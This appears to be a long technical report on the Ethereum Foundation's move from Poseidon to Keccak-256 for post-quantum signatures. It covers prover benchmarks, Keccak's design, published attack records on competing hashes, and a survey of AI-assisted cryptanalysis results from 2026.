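Buterin answered a complaint of this kind the same month, apparently Soleimani's. Solana, Starknet and Stellar all had such a precompile, but he had resisted one on Ethereum because the cryptanalysis programme had found problems in Poseidon2. Fixing them would require either more rounds or a return to Poseidon1. If Ethereum had already built in Poseidon2, applications would have to move to another version, and every new client would still have to implement the old function, even though nobody used it.

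The worry is realistic because contracts that nobody can edit may depend on a precompile forever, so Ethereum's developers are reluctant to remove one. Ethereum added a precompile for BLAKE2 in 2019, and hardly any contracts use it.

Still, the refusal mostly protected client developers. Privacy applications had already chosen Poseidon, and without a precompile they paid more to keep using it. But Buterin's decision kept an unsettled hash out of Ethereum's rules, so when the Foundation changed its mind six months later, it only had to revise research plans.

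### Proofs that work in bits

Ordinary hashes take a lot of work to prove because of the numbers the prover uses, so another way to reduce that work is to change the numbers. Modulo 2, the smallest prime, the only numbers are 0 and 1. Since 2 equals 0, the formula for XOR, $a + b - 2ab$, loses its last term and becomes plain addition, which needs no constraint. AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1, is a single multiplication.

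In 2019, Poseidon's designers tried Starkad, a version of their hash for binary arithmetic. They dropped it because it turned out to be less secure and not especially useful for STARKs. In binary arithmetic, a checker who could draw random tests only from 0 and 1 would miss a cheating prover far too often.

A proving system can instead draw the tests from a binary extension field, in which every number is a string of, say, 128 bits and addition is still XOR. But a prover that stored each bit as a long string would waste as much space as before. Benjamin Diamond and Jim Posen solved this in Binius, a system that packs the data tightly as bits and uses the long strings only for the tests. In *Binius* (2024), Buterin described the system for a wider audience as the next step in a trend that had already taken provers from 256-bit numbers to much smaller ones.

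Binius did not immediately reverse the choice of Poseidon. The notes from early 2025 describe Binius as slightly slower than Plonky3 at proving traditional hashes on ordinary processors. Another system, Hashcaster, could already prove 60,000 Keccak hashes a second, 15 times as many as Plonky3 but less than a third of what Buterin thought Ethereum would need.

The larger gain came in June 2026 with *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026). Flock proves large batches of the same computation, such as 100,000 runs of SHA-256. Since every run follows the same steps, the prover can omit what general systems need to track memory and where each value goes. Most of the remaining work is checking that, for long lists of bits $a$, $b$ and $c$, $c$ equals $a$ AND $b$ in every position. The researchers concentrated on making this check fast.

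Setty (2026), in *BinarySpartan*, reported similar or better speeds in August with a different binary system. All the figures for these two systems come from Apple's M4 Max, a high-end laptop processor:

| System | Processor cores | BLAKE3 per second | SHA-256 per second | Keccak-f per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock | 1 | 82,100 | 42,100 | 30,700 |
| Flock | 10 | more than 660,000 | – | – |
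| BinarySpartan | 12 | 872,000 | 401,000 | 287,000 |

In early 2025, Poseidon2 was about 60 times faster to prove than BLAKE3. Flock's ten-core result reduces that lead to about 3 times when compared with Plonky3's old Poseidon2 figure. The comparison is rough because the machines differ, and provers for Poseidon have probably improved too. Even so, the remaining speed advantage looks too small to justify years of extra cryptanalysis.

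According to Rothblum, proving a hash with Flock takes about 170 times as long as computing it for SHA-256, and 245 times as long for Keccak. General proving systems, which can handle any program, typically take 10,000 to a million times as long as running the program. Flock's ratios slightly understate its overhead, as Rothblum acknowledges, because the ordinary hashing in the comparison ran one hash at a time and didn't use the processor's special instructions for SHA-256 and SHA-3, which would have made it faster.

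At 160 hashes per signature, 660,000 hashes a second is enough for roughly 4,000 signatures a second. Ethereum's validators cast about 2,300 votes a second on average, so in theory one laptop could prove the hashing for all of them. But Flock does not yet verify complete signatures. It can prove chains of hashes and paths through Merkle trees, and Bünz and colleagues say it could in principle be extended to the rest. They wrote the code with help from AI coding agents, and Rothblum does not recommend it for production use. Ivezic is also cautious because in March the security firm OtterSec found the same serious implementation error in six proving systems, including Binius64, the newer version of Binius.

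Rothblum also objects to special-purpose hashes for a reason unrelated to attacks. Poseidon takes little computation to prove only in a system that uses the prime its settings were designed for. leanVM's designers had chosen the KoalaBear prime partly because it suited Poseidon2. If developers later want a better prover that doesn't use the same prime, they have to change the hash as well or lose the advantage. SHA-256 and Keccak give the same output whatever system proves them, so Ethereum could replace its prover without changing anyone's keys. Rothblum works for Succinct, a company that sells proving technology, and sits on the Poseidon initiative's advisory board, but his argument doesn't depend on either role.

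### The August 2026 reversal

On 13 August 2026, Justin Drake announced that the Foundation would abandon Poseidon in Ethereum's own protocol and move to SHA or BLAKE. He called the work on Poseidon an eight-year detour that had cost an eight-figure sum. The design work began in 2018, which fits his figure of eight years. An eight-figure sum is at least $10 million, far more than the prizes and grants, so most of it must have gone on other work.

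Drake thought researchers had spent those years looking for SNARK-friendly hashes when they should have been looking for hash-friendly SNARKs. He added that Ethereum no longer had to wait years for the cryptanalysis of Poseidon to mature. He also mentioned recent AI-assisted attacks on other cryptography, although the only announced AI result on Poseidon was a modest improvement.

Drake said a laptop could prove about a million traditional hashes a second, with roughly 100 times the work of computing them, which was faster than the published figures. Ivezic attributes the extra speed to SNARK.fast, an automated project that uses AI to optimise proving code. Its best quoted result is 1.8 million BLAKE3 hashes a second, but it has published neither a paper nor a description of its method. Sreeram Kannan of Eigen Labs separately said that joint work with the Foundation and Succinct had made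 proving about 2.5 times faster. Setty's paper was first submitted two days before Drake's post, and its revised version reports 872,000 BLAKE3 hashes a second. That makes Drake's figure believable for BLAKE3, but the paper doesn't provide similar support for SHA-256 or Keccak.

The announcement did not name a single function. wublock's cryptocurrency newsletter, *Weekly Project Updates*, mentions SHA2 and BLAKE2s, and other reports named SHA-256 or BLAKE3. Keccak, the eventual choice, was not on the shortlist, possibly because of its speed. Setty's 287,000 Keccak hashes a second were above Buterin's estimate but below the roughly 374,000 that Ivezic calculates for the current validators. Speed was no longer an obstacle at the Foundation's figure of more than 500,000, which Danga reported in November.

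The Foundation wanted to leave Poseidon for safety reasons, and could do so because provers had become faster. If ordinary hashes had still been 60 times slower to prove, it would probably have kept Poseidon1, added some rounds and continued paying people to attack it. Rollups that already use Poseidon can keep using it, and the initiative's unfinished work is still valuable to them.

### The argument on ethresear.ch

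Two threads on Ethereum's research forum show how hard it is to argue about Poseidon's security in general terms. The first, *Poseidon hash for Ethereum is NOT secure!*, began before Drake's announcement with the objection that Poseidon offered only 127.5 bits of security against ordinary computers and 63.75 against quantum ones. Those figures are for the version that reserves one 255-bit number. Another participant replied that a developer who wanted more security could reserve two, roughly doubling both figures.

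The author answered that a wider Poseidon would lose its advantage. A version that works on ten numbers needs 91 rounds, which the author counted as 910 operations, claiming that Keccak would then be more efficient. That count assumes every round raises all ten numbers to the fifth power. Only eight rounds do, and the other 83 raise just one, so there are $8 \times 10 + 83 = 163$ fifth powers, or 489 constraints. Even 910 would be far fewer than Keccak needs in a prime field. The quantum figure isn't specific to Poseidon either, because the designers of leanXMSS aim for 64 bits whatever the hash. The thread's headline therefore gave the wrong reason, although a participant writing after the reversal remarked that the Foundation seemed to have listened.

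The second thread, *Poseidon2b is secure!*, from late August, defends one specific version of the hash, which works on four 128-bit numbers. Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues (2025) had adapted the hash to binary fields in *Poseidon(2)b* so that it could also benefit from systems like Binius. The thread's author points out that the strongest part of the ETH Zurich attacks applies only to versions that work on 12 or more numbers. By the author's calculation, the part that does apply would take about $2^{410}$ steps, far above the 128-bit target. The author does not claim that no better attack exists, and invites others to find one. This argument is more careful than the first thread's, but it addresses only the published attacks, and the Foundation's doubts were about attacks nobody had found yet.

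Another participant asked why anyone with a binary proving system would still choose Poseidon over SHA3 or BLAKE2. The author answered that Poseidon proofs take less time to check. In a Binius benchmark, Keccak was faster to prove than Poseidon2b (0.43 seconds against 0.56) and its proof was smaller, but checking the proof took 47 milliseconds, against 6.5 for Poseidon2b. The other participant suspected that the benchmark used a poor implementation of Keccak, and neither side produced a better one. On Ethereum, 47 milliseconds would be a small part of a twelve-second slot, but slow checking would matter more when aggregators merge proofs.

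## How Keccak-256 works and how it compared with SHA-256, BLAKE2 and BLAKE3

After dropping Poseidon, the Foundation had four general-purpose hashes to choose from. SHA-256, BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 mix data by adding 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Keccak uses only simple operations on bits, inside a construction called a sponge. It was designed and the construction named by Guido Bertoni, Joan Daemen, Michaël Peeters and Gilles Van Assche.

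### The sponge

Keccak-256 works on a state of 1,600 bits, which starts as all zeros. The program pads the message until its length is a multiple of 136 bytes (1,088 bits) and cuts it into blocks of that size. It XORs the first block into the first 1,088 bits of the state, then scrambles all 1,600 bits with the core function, Keccak-f. It does the same with each remaining block. After the last block, the first 256 bits of the state are the hash. Cryptographers call processing the blocks "absorbing" and reading out the hash "squeezing".

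A post-quantum Ethereum would mostly hash short inputs. Two neighbouring hashes in a Merkle tree take up 64 bytes, so they fit into one block and need one run of Keccak-f. The 46 chain ends of a leanXMSS signature take up 1,472 bytes and need eleven runs.

The message never enters the other 512 bits of the state directly. Docs.rs' *asmcrypto 0.1.2*, the documentation for an Ethereum code library, calls these bits by their usual name, the capacity. The capacity matters because anyone with the full state can run Keccak-f backwards. The published hash reveals only 256 of the 1,600 bits, which leaves far too many possibilities for an attacker to try them all. The size of the capacity also limits how secure a sponge can be. Against an attacker who finds no flaw in Keccak-f, a 512-bit capacity gives at most $2^{512/2} = 2^{256}$ steps of protection, which is as much as a 256-bit hash can use.

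SHA-256 outputs its entire internal state, so someone who knows the hash and length of a secret text can calculate the hash of that text with certain additions at the end. *Reasons to prefer blake3 over sha256*, from the file-storage project Peergos, lists protection against this as an advantage of BLAKE3. Keccak has the same protection. This protection makes little difference to Ethereum's trees and signatures, whose inputs have fixed lengths.

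The other two members of the family that the Foundation recommended, SHAKE256 and Keccak-duplex, use the same absorbing and squeezing stages. SHAKE256 absorbs a seed and then squeezes out output, running Keccak-f again whenever it needs more. Keccak-duplex, which Cryptured lists for proof-related work, alternates between the two stages. A prover absorbs its first commitment, squeezes out the checker's first random question, absorbs the answer and squeezes out the next question. Each question then depends on everything that came before it, and the prover never has to hash earlier material again.

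### Five steps, repeated 24 times

Keccak-f arranges its 1,600 bits as a five-by-five grid of 64-bit words. It then runs 24 rounds, each with five steps named after Greek letters:

- Theta calculates the XOR of every column of five bits and mixes the results from two nearby columns into each bit.
- Rho rotates the words by different distances, so bits that shared a position in their words move apart.
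- Pi moves the words to new places in the grid.
- Chi changes each bit according to the next two bits in its row.
- Iota XORs a constant into one word, with a different constant in each round.

Theta does most of the spreading. Flipping one bit of its input flips eleven bits of its output, and within three rounds that change can affect the entire state. Rho and pi keep the same bits from being combined again in the next round.

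All of this would be useless without chi. The other steps use only XOR, rotation and rearrangement, so a function built from them alone would amount to a set of linear equations that anyone could solve with school algebra. Chi adds multiplication. It replaces a bit $a_i$ with

$$a_i \oplus \big((1 \oplus a_{i+1}) \cdot a_{i+2}\big)$$

so the bit flips exactly when its first neighbour is 0 and its second is 1. The row 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, for example. After one round, each bit of the state is a formula that multiplies at most two input bits together. After two rounds the products can contain four bits, after three rounds eight, and after ten rounds more than a thousand.

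Iota's constants prevent a serious flaw. Without them, every round would be identical and would treat all 64 positions in a word alike, so an input with a repeating pattern would produce a hash with a repeating pattern.

Chi also accounts for nearly all the proving work in a binary system such as Flock, where XOR adds no constraints. It performs one multiplication per bit per round, or $1{,}600 \times 24 = 38{,}400$ for each run of Keccak-f. BLAKE3 needs about 10,400 multiplications to mix one 64-byte block, most of them for the carries in its additions.

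### Keccak's path through the NIST competition

In 2004 and 2005, researchers found collisions in MD5, then a widely used hash, and showed how to find them in SHA-1 with less work than brute force. SHA-256 has a similar overall design, and NIST worried that similar attacks might work on it too. In 2007 it opened a public competition for a new standard. It received 64 entries, accepted 51, and narrowed them to 14 and then to five finalists: BLAKE, Grøstl, JH, Keccak and Skein.

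Designers could strengthen their entries during the competition. Keccak went from 18 rounds to 24. The 256-bit version of BLAKE went from 10 rounds to 14, according to the encyclopedia article *BLAKE (hash function)*. NIST chose Keccak in October 2012, partly for its large security margin and partly because it differs so much from SHA-256 that one discovery would be unlikely to break both.

In 2013, NIST proposed reducing Keccak's capacity to make it faster, which would have lowered a 256-bit hash's resistance to preimage attacks from $2^{256}$ steps to $2^{128}$. Cryptographers objected, and NIST went back to the original capacity.

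NIST kept a later change, which is why Ethereum's hash differs from the standard. SHA3-256 and SHAKE256 use the same capacity, so with identical padding the first 256 bits of their outputs would be the same for any message. To prevent this, NIST had each function add its own few bits to the end of the message. In practice, the first padding byte is 06 in hexadecimal for SHA3-256 and 1F for SHAKE256. Ethereum's developers had already built on the competition version, whose first padding byte is 01. They launched the network on 30 July 2015, six days before NIST published the final standard.

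To hash "hello", Keccak-256 fills its 136-byte block with the five letters, the byte 01, 129 zero bytes and a final byte of 80. SHA3-256 changes only the 01, to 06. The hash of an empty input begins c5d24601 with Ethereum's padding and a7ffc6f8 with NIST's. Neither padding is safer, and an attack on one function would almost certainly work on the other, so Ethereum benefits from research on SHA-3. Keccak-256's padding also differs from SHAKE256's, so Ethereum can use both functions without their producing the same output from the same message.

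The older padding has a practical drawback. Approved hardware and software libraries offer SHA3-256, and a bank that must follow NIST's standards cannot use Keccak-256 to meet them. NIST is still developing the standard family, and its *SHA-3 Derived Functions* (2026) announced a draft revision in October that lets programs feed in data and request output piece by piece.

### What guessing costs

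Every well-designed hash with a 256-bit output offers the same protection against attackers who can only guess:

| Goal | Ordinary computer | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Preimage | $2^{256}$ | $2^{128}$ |
| Collision | $2^{128}$ | $2^{85}$ with a vast quantum memory, about $2^{102}$ with ordinary storage |

These figures count attempts but not the work each one requires. In 2016 Matthew Amy and colleagues designed quantum circuits for preimage searches on SHA-256 and SHA3-256 and estimated the total work, including error correction. Both searches required about $2^{166}$ basic operations, up to 275 billion times the $2^{128}$ attempts in the simpler count.

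The figure of $2^{85}$ for collisions is less worrying than it looks, because the attack behind it needs an impractical amount of memory. A commenter on *Tasklist for post-quantum ETH*, a thread on Ethereum's research forum, cites this cube-root estimate and suggests that Ethereum might need 384-bit hashes. Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp published the attack in 1998. It requires storing about $2^{85}$ hash values in memory that the quantum computer can search in superposition. At 32 bytes each, they would take up more than $10^{27}$ bytes, thousands of times all the digital data in the world. Daniel Bernstein argued in 2009 that anyone with that much hardware would do better to use it for an ordinary parallel search.

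A 2017 method by André Chailloux, María Naya-Plasencia and André Schrottenloher avoids the quantum memory. It needs about $2^{51}$ stored values, or about 80 petabytes, which a large data centre could hold. But the number of steps rises to about $2^{102}$, and a single quantum computer performing a billion steps a second would need around 200 trillion years. So 256 bits should be enough, unless somebody finds a much better general method. In that case, Keccak could produce longer outputs without a new design, since its capacity is large enough to protect a 512-bit hash against collisions. The change would still make Ethereum's signatures and tree paths longer.

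### How far published attacks reach

Guessing takes the same number of steps for all four candidates, so the comparison depended on attacks that exploit a function's particular design. No published attack comes close to breaking a full version. Analysts improve the records for reduced versions every few years, so the table dates each record that belongs to a particular paper. A practical attack is one someone can carry out. A theoretical attack needs fewer steps than guessing, but still far more than anyone could run.

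| | Keccak-256 | SHA-256 | BLAKE2 | BLAKE3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 2008 | 2001 | 2012 | 2020 |
| Rounds in the full function | 24 | 64 | 10 or 12 | 7 |
| Practical collisions | 5 rounds (2019) | 31 rounds (2024) | – | 2 rounds |
| Theoretical collisions | 6 rounds, with a quantum computer (2022) | – | 2.5 rounds (2009, on BLAKE) | – |
| Practical preimages | 3 rounds (2023) | – | – | – |
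| Theoretical preimages | 4 rounds (2021) | 45 rounds (2012) | 2.75 rounds (2015) | – |
| Proved per second, one core | 30,700 | 42,100 | – | 82,100 |
| Code in execution clients | Contract instruction | Precompile | Precompile for the core of BLAKE2b | None |

The speeds come from Flock. The two-round figure for BLAKE3 comes from Peergos, who applies it to feasible attacks in general. BLAKE2 has 10 rounds in its 32-bit version, BLAKE2s, and 12 in its 64-bit version, BLAKE2b.

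Some theoretical results are so weak that they mostly interest specialists. The 45-round preimage attack on SHA-256 takes about $2^{255.5}$ steps, which saves less than a third of the work of guessing. The four-round attack on Keccak-256 takes about $2^{218}$ steps.

Rounds also differ in how much they do. A Keccak round changes the entire state, while a SHA-256 round calculates new values for only two of the state's eight words and shifts the others along. The proportion of rounds reached by practical collisions is a better guide to the security margin than the number of rounds left, though still a rough one. Practical collisions reach 48% of SHA-256's rounds and 21% of Keccak's, even though SHA-256 has the most rounds left, with 33 against Keccak's 19.

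### The reasons for and against each candidate

The Foundation counted that collision record against SHA-256, although SHA-256 and the other functions it considered all look safe today. The record for practical collisions moved from 28 rounds in 2013 to 31 in 2024, and each further round is usually much harder to attack than the last. In a weaker setting, where the attacker may also choose the function's starting value, researchers had reached 39 rounds by 2024. Real uses of SHA-256 fix that value, so such collisions do not directly affect them. A hash that has to last for decades should preferably be the one with the largest gap between the best known attacks and the full function.

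The Foundation complains that BLAKE3 has had little cryptanalysis, but BLAKE3's supporters point to the analysis of its predecessor BLAKE. BLAKE3 mixes data in almost the same way as BLAKE2s, which descends from BLAKE, a finalist in the competition that Keccak won. Peergos points out that NIST, in its final report, found that BLAKE had been analysed in more depth than Keccak. But NIST was judging a function with 14 rounds, and BLAKE3 has seven. Keccak has also drawn more analysis since then, because a standard attracts more analysts than a finalist does. ML-DSA uses Keccak internally and SLH-DSA can use it too, so anyone looking for weaknesses in those signature schemes has a reason to study it.

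BLAKE3's designers chose seven rounds deliberately. In *Too Much Crypto* (2019), Jean-Philippe Aumasson, who helped design BLAKE2 and BLAKE3, argued that designers waste computing time on rounds that add no protection. He thought seven rounds would be enough for BLAKE2s and ten for SHA-3. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), he argues that language models will not break well-designed ciphers and hashes. Project Eleven's *The Quantum Threat to Blockchains* describes a proposal by Aumasson and three co-authors to make ML-DSA and SLH-DSA faster by replacing the hashes inside them with BLAKE3.

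Aumasson may well be right that BLAKE3's seven rounds are enough, but they leave little room if he is wrong. If practical attacks advanced by three rounds on each function over the next twenty years, they would reach eight of Keccak's 24 rounds and five of BLAKE3's seven. Ethereum's developers would probably then start planning a replacement for BLAKE3, but they could safely ignore the attacks on Keccak.

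Keccak's designers now consider 24 rounds more than necessary. In 2023 they published TurboSHAKE, a version of SHAKE with 12 rounds. In *MiniSHAKE* (Van Keer et al., 2026), they define a family of hash functions with 12 rounds and a state of only 800 bits, for programs that hash many very short messages. Ethereum's signatures match this use rather well. With half the rounds and half the state, each hash function call would need a quarter of the multiplications, 9,600 instead of 38,400.

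These variants would have given the Foundation much faster proofs, but either one would add a new function to clients, so Ethereum would lose the convenience that was one reason to choose Keccak-256. The existing cryptanalysis would still apply to a 12-round version of the same core, and the published collision attacks reach only half of its rounds. MiniSHAKE's smaller state has been studied much less. The 12-round version looks like a reasonable fallback if proving turns out to be too slow.

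BLAKE2 is the hardest candidate to fault on security, with more rounds than BLAKE3 and over a decade of wide use. Ethereum's existing support for it is less useful than it appears, though. *Towards Efficient Hashing in Ethereum Smart Contracts*, a 2021 study, explains that clients contain only the compression function of BLAKE2b, not an instruction for the complete hash. The version discussed in August was BLAKE2s, whose 32-bit arithmetic needs different code.

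Contracts can use Keccak-256 more cheaply than any other hash. Hashing 64 bytes costs 42 gas with the built-in instruction, while SHA-256 costs 84 gas plus at least 100 for calling the precompile. According to *SPHINCS minus*, the project began when its developers were talking with Buterin and noticed that this cheap instruction could replace the hash in SPHINCS+.

### The price in speed

As Danga reports, the Foundation accepted that Keccak takes longer to prove than BLAKE3 and that ordinary processors compute it more slowly than SHA-256, partly because many of them have special instructions for SHA-256. The slower computation is easier to work around. A library documented on Docs.rs computes eight Keccak hashes in parallel on one processor core, and hash-based signatures consist of many independent chains that can be computed this way.

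Proving speeds need some care, because benchmarks count runs of the core function and the candidates take in different amounts of data per run. SHA-256 handles 64 bytes at a time and needs at least nine bytes of padding, so it takes two runs to hash a pair of 32-byte values. Keccak and BLAKE3 each take one. Flock's single-core speeds then give the following numbers of complete hashes per second:

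| Input | Keccak-256 | SHA-256 | BLAKE3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 32-byte hashes in a Merkle tree | 30,700 | 21,000 | 82,100 |
| One 2,048-byte piece of a blob | 1,900 | 1,300 | 2,500 |

Keccak is therefore faster to prove than SHA-256 for the Merkle trees that Ethereum would use everywhere, although SHA-256 is faster in the raw benchmark. Developers could recover SHA-256's lost speed by omitting its padding for fixed-length inputs, but the result would no longer be the standard function. BLAKE3's lead over Keccak shrinks from 2.7 times for pairs of hashes to 1.3 times for blob data.

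The gap is wider in the Foundation's own November figures, where BLAKE3's 2.2 million operations a second are about 4.4 times leanVM's 500,000 for Keccak on its target hardware. BinarySpartan's ratio of 3.0 is close to Flock's, so either the Foundation's two figures come from different machines or the BLAKE3 prover is better tuned.

If provers could spread the work over the whole slot, the validators' votes would require about 390,000 Keccak operations a second, which would keep one target machine busy 78% of the time. BLAKE3 would use about 18% of a machine. If the aggregators had only three seconds, the rate would rise to 1.56 million a second. Keccak would then need four machines, since three would fall just short, while BLAKE3 would still need only one. Three more machines are a trivial expense for a network of Ethereum's size, even if several aggregators repeat the same work.

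Dividing the votes further reduces each participant's load. Validators already spread their votes over 64 subnetworks. If one aggregator served each subnetwork, it would receive about 440 signatures per slot. To finish in three seconds, it would have to prove about 24,000 Keccak operations per second. Flock can prove more than that on a single laptop core. The calculation leaves out the rest of the signature check and the merging of proofs, so a real aggregator would need more than one core, but it suggests that Keccak does not by itself exclude small operators.

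These speeds are also recent, and the software is improving quickly. COIN360, a cryptocurrency data site, reports that Flock proves SHA-256 more than nine times as fast as Binius64. Further improvements could make BLAKE3's advantage irrelevant within a few years, or developers could find bugs whose fixes slow the software down.

### If Keccak fails

The most common objection to the recommendation is that relying on one hash creates a single point of failure. How much would break along with Keccak depends on what the attacker can do.

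Hash functions have usually failed in stages, starting with collisions. Researchers could produce MD5 collisions by 2004, but more than two decades later nobody has published a practical way to find its preimages. For SHA-1, researchers published the first theoretical collision attack in 2005 and produced an actual collision in 2017. If Keccak failed in the same way, a thief still could not forge an ordinary hash-based signature, because that would require finding an input that hashes to a value somebody else has already fixed. Existing account addresses would be safe for the same reason.

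Blob commitments and SNARKs would be in immediate danger, because whoever builds the tree chooses all of its contents and could prepare two versions with the same root. The votes would then fail too, even with sound signatures, because validators would see only leanVM's proof that somebody had checked the signatures. The objection therefore holds for Ethereum's consensus even with the milder kind of break.

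Part of the plan would also remove a protection that Ethereum has now. The consensus layer summarises its records with SHA-256, so a flaw in Keccak would leave the list of validators and their deposits intact. If the layer moves to Keccak, as the Foundation recommends, such a flaw could compromise that list. Keeping these records on SHA-256 would avoid this risk, but any SNARK about validators would then have to prove both functions.

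Ethereum could store both the Keccak-256 and the SHA-256 value at every point in every chain and tree, so that an attacker would have to break both hashes. A leanXMSS signature would grow from 2,536 bytes to about 5,000. At Flock's speeds, proving each step in a Merkle tree would take about two and a half times as long. These increases aren't obviously too much for a network that protects hundreds of billions of dollars, and using both hashes may become more attractive as provers improve.

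A spare hash function that stays unused until needed would add much less overhead. Coratger and colleagues suggest an approach like this, in which validators register keys for several hash functions in advance. If Keccak's first failure involved only collisions, the registered spare keys would remain trustworthy. The network would also need a tested prover and tree format for the second hash to combine votes made with those keys.

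*Cryptographic canaries and backups*, a proposal on Ethereum's research forum, would automate the switch to a backup hash function. Its premise is that Ethereum should last for centuries while "cryptographic primitives break down on the order of decades". Leaving the choice of hash to each user would not solve the problem, it argues, because it is useful for all of the protocol's trees to share one. A canary contract would detect that a function had become unsafe and make the protocol change to the backup. For example, the contract might hold a reward for finding a collision in a version of Keccak with far fewer rounds, and claiming it would trigger the change.

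A reply in *Cryptographic canaries and backups* gives reasons to doubt that this would work. An attacker with a powerful secret method could gain far more by using it than by collecting the reward, and if researchers announced their method, people could organise the switch without a contract. The reply adds that it is hard to design a canary that reacts before the real system is at risk.

In 2013 the developer Peter Todd set up rewards on Bitcoin for collisions in several hash functions. Somebody collected the SHA-1 reward, about 2.5 bitcoin, in February 2017, on the day that researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first SHA-1 collision. The reward gave no early warning. But it was worth less than $3,000 at the time, and the computing power behind that collision cost far more, so the case is weak evidence of how people would respond to a reward of many millions.

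The reply does not mention another risk of automatic switching. A bug in the canary could force the whole network onto a backup when nothing was wrong, and a rival or prankster would have a reason to look for one. A contract that only raised an alarm and left the decision to developers would avoid this, but the response would be slower. The canary thread on ethresear.ch was active as late as September 2026, and on 3 December someone opened another thread there on separating a user's identity from any particular algorithm, so that an account could remain in use after its original cryptography was replaced.

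## What AI has so far done to cryptography

Human analysts set the records for attacks on Keccak and SHA-256, usually after years of work. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published attacks on other designs that an unreleased model had found with little human help. More announcements followed in November and December. Most of the published attacks would take far too much computation to carry out or work only on a deliberately weakened version of the target. Some of the latest findings concern systems in use, but the companies have kept the details secret.

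### Anthropic's results of July 2026

The most serious result concerned Hawk, a lattice scheme whose small keys and signatures had made it attractive for blockchain accounts. Hawk had reached the third round of a NIST process for choosing additional post-quantum signatures, after two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in computing charges. The researcher who supervised the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised it on managing the project.

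The attack cuts Hawk's effective key size in half. For Hawk-256, a small version meant as a target for analysts, the work of recovering a private key fell from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but the designers would have to double the keys to restore the intended security, and Hawk would then lose much of its size advantage. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the Hawk team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from the NIST process on 29 July. Nobody had to change any software, because Hawk was only a candidate.

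Anthropic's other targets were ciphers, which encrypt data with a secret key, and hash functions. The main attacks were on versions with fewer rounds.

| Target | Rounds attacked | Cost of the best earlier attack | Anthropic's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 (cipher) | 7 of 10 | $2^{105}$ chosen messages | 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA (cipher) | 13 of 24 | $2^{98}$ message pairs and $2^{86}$ work | Fewer than $2^{30}$ messages and under an hour on a desktop computer |
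| Serpent-128 (cipher) | 6 of 32 | More than $2^{70}$ message pairs and $2^{90}$ decryptions | A practical attack |
| Salsa20 (cipher), Poseidon and SHA-1 (hashes) | – | – | Gains of less than ten times |

None of this affects a system in use. The AES attack falls three rounds short of the full cipher, and the attacker would need the victim to encrypt more than $10^{32}$ bytes of chosen data. The LEA attack is much more practical, since Anthropic has run it from start to finish, but it falls eleven rounds short of the full cipher.

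A tenfold gain removes a little over three bits of security. The gain on Poseidon is tiny compared with what human researchers at ETH Zurich had achieved against Poseidon2 in February. SHA-1 has been unsafe for years. Salsa20 is somewhat relevant because BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 descend from the same family of designs, but we can infer little about either of them from a gain this small.

In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green judged the Hawk and AES results very different in quality. The Hawk result is also easier to check, because anyone can run the attack on the small version and see whether it recovers the key. The AES attack is impossible to run, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in the method, which the model had found in about a week. An AI-generated attack on Keccak would probably be hard to check for the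 same reason, since it would almost certainly be theoretical at first. Anthropic expects human checking to become a bottleneck for the whole field.

### RSA and isogenies

Google DeepMind's November 2026 work was on 1024-bit RSA. RSA is an older public-key method whose security depends on how hard it is to factor large numbers.

A weakness confined to 1024-bit RSA keys would matter only for old systems. NIST stopped approving keys of that size for new signatures after 2013, and cryptographers already thought a well-funded organisation could factor one. Modern systems use RSA keys of at least 2048 bits, and Ethereum's accounts and validators don't use RSA.

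Justin Drake has also cited a recent result on isogenies, the basis of the signature scheme SQIsign. His mention does not establish how large a part AI played in finding the result, so it may not belong in a case about AI. Nor does it establish how much security SQIsign has lost. SQIsign is not a NIST standard and Ethereum does not use it, so for now the result matters mainly to people choosing future schemes.

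### The lattice papers of 30 November

Anthropic's next results concerned the mathematical problems underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the lattice standards for key exchange and signatures. They came out after a weekend of rumours that an AI company had found a way to break widely used encryption. In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) reports that the company produced the work with unreleased Claude models and shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, had seen the drafts, and the group published an assessment on the same day as the papers.

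Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity keeps keys small. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time, for a fixed number of components, as

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

where $n$ is the size of each component. Earlier attacks took exponential time, which grows much faster. For example, $2^n$ goes from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$ when $n$ doubles from 256 to 512, while $n^{\log_2 n}$ goes only from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$.

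The formula leaves out a constant in the exponent that matters greatly for real systems. Raising that constant from 1 to 16 would raise the number of operations at $n = 256$ from $2^{64}$ to $2^{1024}$. CIRG finds that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The group calls this scale "galactic". Previously known attacks need far less computation but are still impractical. Babbush and colleagues estimated that a quantum computer could break one of Ethereum's present account keys with at most 90 million of its slowest operations, or about $2^{26}$.

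ML-KEM and ML-DSA also reach their higher security levels by adding components while keeping $n$ at 256, so the new algorithm's advantage does not grow in step with the security level of the versions in use. Ryan (2026) states in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better attack using quantum computers on unstructured lattices. Its other papers strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. These would be an awkward choice for Ethereum because they are slower and need larger keys, but the result shows that AI can increase confidence in a scheme as well as reduce it.

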